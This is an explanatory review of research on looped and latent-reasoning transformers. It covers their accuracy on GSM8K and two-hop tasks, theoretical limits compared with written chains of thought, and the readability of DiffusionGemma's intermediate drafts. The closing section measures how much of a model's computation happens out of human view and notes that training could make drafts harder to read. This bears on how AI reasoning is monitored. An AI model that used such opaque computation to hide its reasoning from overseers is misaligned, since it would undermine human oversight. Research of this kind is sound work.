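A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* transformer feeds the output of its layers back through the same layers several times before answering. Four layers run eight times provide the depth of 32 layers with the weights of four. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes designs, such as that of Geiping and colleagues, in which users can increase the number of loops after training. Saunshi and colleagues trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of text. According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), these models leaned more towards reasoning than ordinary models of the same effective depth, but were worse at memorising.

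Fan and colleagues applied looping to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They put 150 extra positions between the question and the answer, 25 for each of up to six solution steps, and ran the whole model over them six times. They trained the model to predict the tokens of a written solution at these positions after the last loop. The model answered 70.0% of GSM8K correctly, compared with 71.5% for written chains and 38.3% for immediate answers.

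A version trained only on the final answers, without the written solutions, scored 63.3%. So the loops and extra positions recovered 25.0 of the 33.2 points, and the written solutions added another 6.7. This is the strongest sign in these GSM8K studies that serial computation was missing.

The comparison still changes two things at once, since it adds both loops and extra positions. Extra positions can help without loops, as filler tokens do for some models. The number of positions clearly mattered in the full method, which scored only 49.7% with one position per step instead of 25. Meta had also already trained the starting model to follow instructions, so the model had very probably learned from many written solutions.

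Fan and colleagues varied the number of loops in two ways, by training a separate model for each number and by running the six-loop model for fewer loops:

| Loops | Model trained for this number | Six-loop model stopped at this number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Much of the steep rise in the middle column comes from training failing to find good weights at low depth, rather than from a depth limit. Both columns describe the same architecture with the same depth, so weights that reach 40.0% with two loops exist, but training for two loops didn't find them. The resulting model scored well below one that answers immediately without any loops. The right-hand column is a better guide to what each depth allows, though its scores are probably still too low because the model was never trained to stop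 early.

### Four layers twice or eight layers once

Looping adds depth, but it also reuses the same weights in every loop. Kohli and colleagues separated the two effects with small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. Each test question combined two facts that had never been part of a two-hop question in training. A four-layer transformer got none of these questions right. When the same four layers were run twice, the model learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the training data. With four loops, it needed only about 2,000.

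Extra depth alone did not help on these questions. An ordinary eight-layer transformer has the same depth as four layers run twice, but it never scored above zero. It could identify the bridge entity but not take the second hop. Kohli and colleagues explain that nothing in training pushed the model to store those second facts in its upper layers, where it would need them. In a looped model, the second run uses the same weights as the first, so every stored fact is available again. This supports the earlier idea that models fail two-hop questions because facts are in the wrong layers.

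Looping doesn't always solve the problem. Zhang and Chen trained their looped transformer on every token, and it answered almost none of their two-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues, by contrast, trained only on the final answer.

Loops still increase the number of steps a model can follow on tasks that don't require stored facts. Gan and colleagues trained SanSi, a looped decision model, on liar chains of one to eight steps. They counted a length as reached if the model was at least 75% accurate at that length and every shorter one. SanSi reached 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four, longer than any chain in its training. On the object swaps, it reached 2 steps after one loop and 9 after eight. Qwen3.5-4B, which has three times as many parameters but makes a single pass, reached 3 steps on both tasks.

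The reach grows with each loop, so a shortage of serial steps is the natural explanation. Shared weights may also help, because each loop can apply the same rule again, whereas an ordinary model has to learn the rule separately in each layer. The right control would be an ordinary transformer with four times as many layers.

### How many latent steps help

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, found that running all the latent thoughts a model was trained with can lower its accuracy. If each latent thought did the work of one written step, accuracy should rise until the model had as many thoughts as the problem has steps. The researchers trained a small predictor to estimate from the thoughts so far whether more would help, and to stop when they wouldn't. Accuracy rose in every setting they tried, and the largest gain was from 71.7% to 78.9%, for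 a GPT-2 model with Coconut on MultiArith. The method also reduced latent computation by up to 29%.

They give a plausible reason for this. On a graph task, early thoughts add candidates further along the path. Later thoughts mostly shift weight among existing candidates, which sometimes overturns a correct answer.

Ning and colleagues used rewards to shorten the latent reasoning of a 1-billion-parameter model. The average number of latent thoughts fell from 6 to 1.76, while accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same, at 50.1%. The same base model scored 26.5% with immediate answers and 57.1% with written chains, so fewer than two thoughts on average recovered 77% of the gain from written reasoning. Either one thought can cover several written steps, or the ordinary layers had learned to do much of the computation during training.

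Some evidence suggests that a thought can cover several steps. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) examined models that search for a path of up to eight hops. The researchers moved latent states between matched problems to see when the answer changed. In a design that passes its thoughts through a narrow bottleneck, the states advanced along the path step by step, but a single latent step handled more than one hop. The pattern was less clear in a design without the bottleneck.

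The number of extra latent steps is therefore a poor measure of extra serial computation. In tests by Ouali and colleagues, raising the compute from a tenth to half of what written reasoning uses improved the older methods' scores by at most 6.1 points, and PCCoT's score fell by 10.5. A method can run a model six times in series without the model learning to use all six runs.

### Written and latent steps in theory

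In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) worked out what each kind of step can do when training is no obstacle. They describe a calculation as a network of small operations that, like a circuit, has a size and a depth. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions (its size) in three rounds (its depth).

A written chain can carry out the operations one at a time, so it needs tokens in proportion to the size. A latent model can do all the operations of one round together because its activations can hold many results at once. It needs iterations in proportion to the depth, or about three in this example instead of seven.

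Xu and Sato compare the limits using the classes TCᵏ, which are like TC0 except that the circuit's depth may grow in proportion to (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ iterations, looped and continuous-thought models can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a written chain of that length can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. For k = 1, about log n loops are enough for the A5 word problem, but a model that writes a chain of about log n tokens can still solve only problems in TC0.

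The advantage is strict only if the classes differ, which nobody has proved. The theorem also allows the latent model to grow wider as the input gets longer and to use different weights for each input length. A real model has one set of weights and a fixed width, so it could fall far short of the theorem's result.

Written chains have an advantage in tasks where random sampling helps. One example is counting how many settings of a hundred switches satisfy a complicated condition. Checking every setting would take far too long, but for some kinds of condition, random samples give a good estimate. A model that picks its written tokens at random can draw such samples, record the results and combine them. The latent models in Xu and Sato's proof cannot, because they compute the same thoughts every time. Xu and Sato show that written chains can approximate some counts and probability distributions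 that latent steps can't, assuming that randomness does help with such problems.

This advantage comes from randomness rather than from words, so the theorem doesn't cover latent methods that start each thought from random noise, as FLaRe does.

Xu and Sato also trained small models. The table shows accuracy on two tasks by number of loops or written steps.

| Task | 2 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 written steps | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
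|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 64 moves | 0.8% | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Connection in a graph of 32 points | 80.8% | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 88.2% | 100% |

Combining 64 moves by multiplying neighbouring pairs takes six rounds, and the looped model succeeded with six loops but not with four. A depth limit would produce this result, although the loops need not correspond to the rounds. A loop also takes more computation than a written step because it recomputes every position.

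Xu and Sato's models succeeded with the 32-step chain, where each written step has to account for two moves, while small transformers trained by He and colleagues stayed at chance on a similar task. Xu and Sato trained their models both on shortened chains and by gradually removing steps, and report the better result. The moves may also have come from a smaller set, which would make two-move steps easier to memorise. Still, the success is further evidence that the earlier failure came from training and not from a lack of layers.

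*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) combines looping with written steps. In its construction, a looped model can carry out L steps internally and write only the last result. According to the paper, a large L makes learning harder because the training text then shows only every L-th result.

### DiffusionGemma's drafts

DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google, lacks the clear boundary between hidden and written steps that these other models have. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles. Each revision passes the next one the current draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens.

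*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the model's opaque serial depth, the longest computation between points that a human can interpret. If nobody can read what passes between revisions, up to 48 revisions count as one hidden computation, with an upper bound of 608,016 steps. That is 28.6 times the bound for the matching Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. If people can read it, the count restarts at each revision, and the bound falls to 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger ratio is about 7 to 10 in ordinary use.

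To find out which count is appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted each blend to its most likely tokens. The model maintained its scores on programming, mathematics and science tests with only the top eight tokens, or with only those above 3% probability. They then looked at the tokens that remained in answers to 800 user prompts. With the 3% threshold, most matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. The top eight included many unrelated tokens, because when one token has most of the probability, the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

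The lower figure therefore seems closer to the truth for this model, though readable drafts don't fully explain how one draft leads to the next. Any token in the block can change at each revision, and later words can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result depends on how Google designed and trained DiffusionGemma, and that extensive training that rewards correct outcomes could make a similar model's drafts much harder to read.
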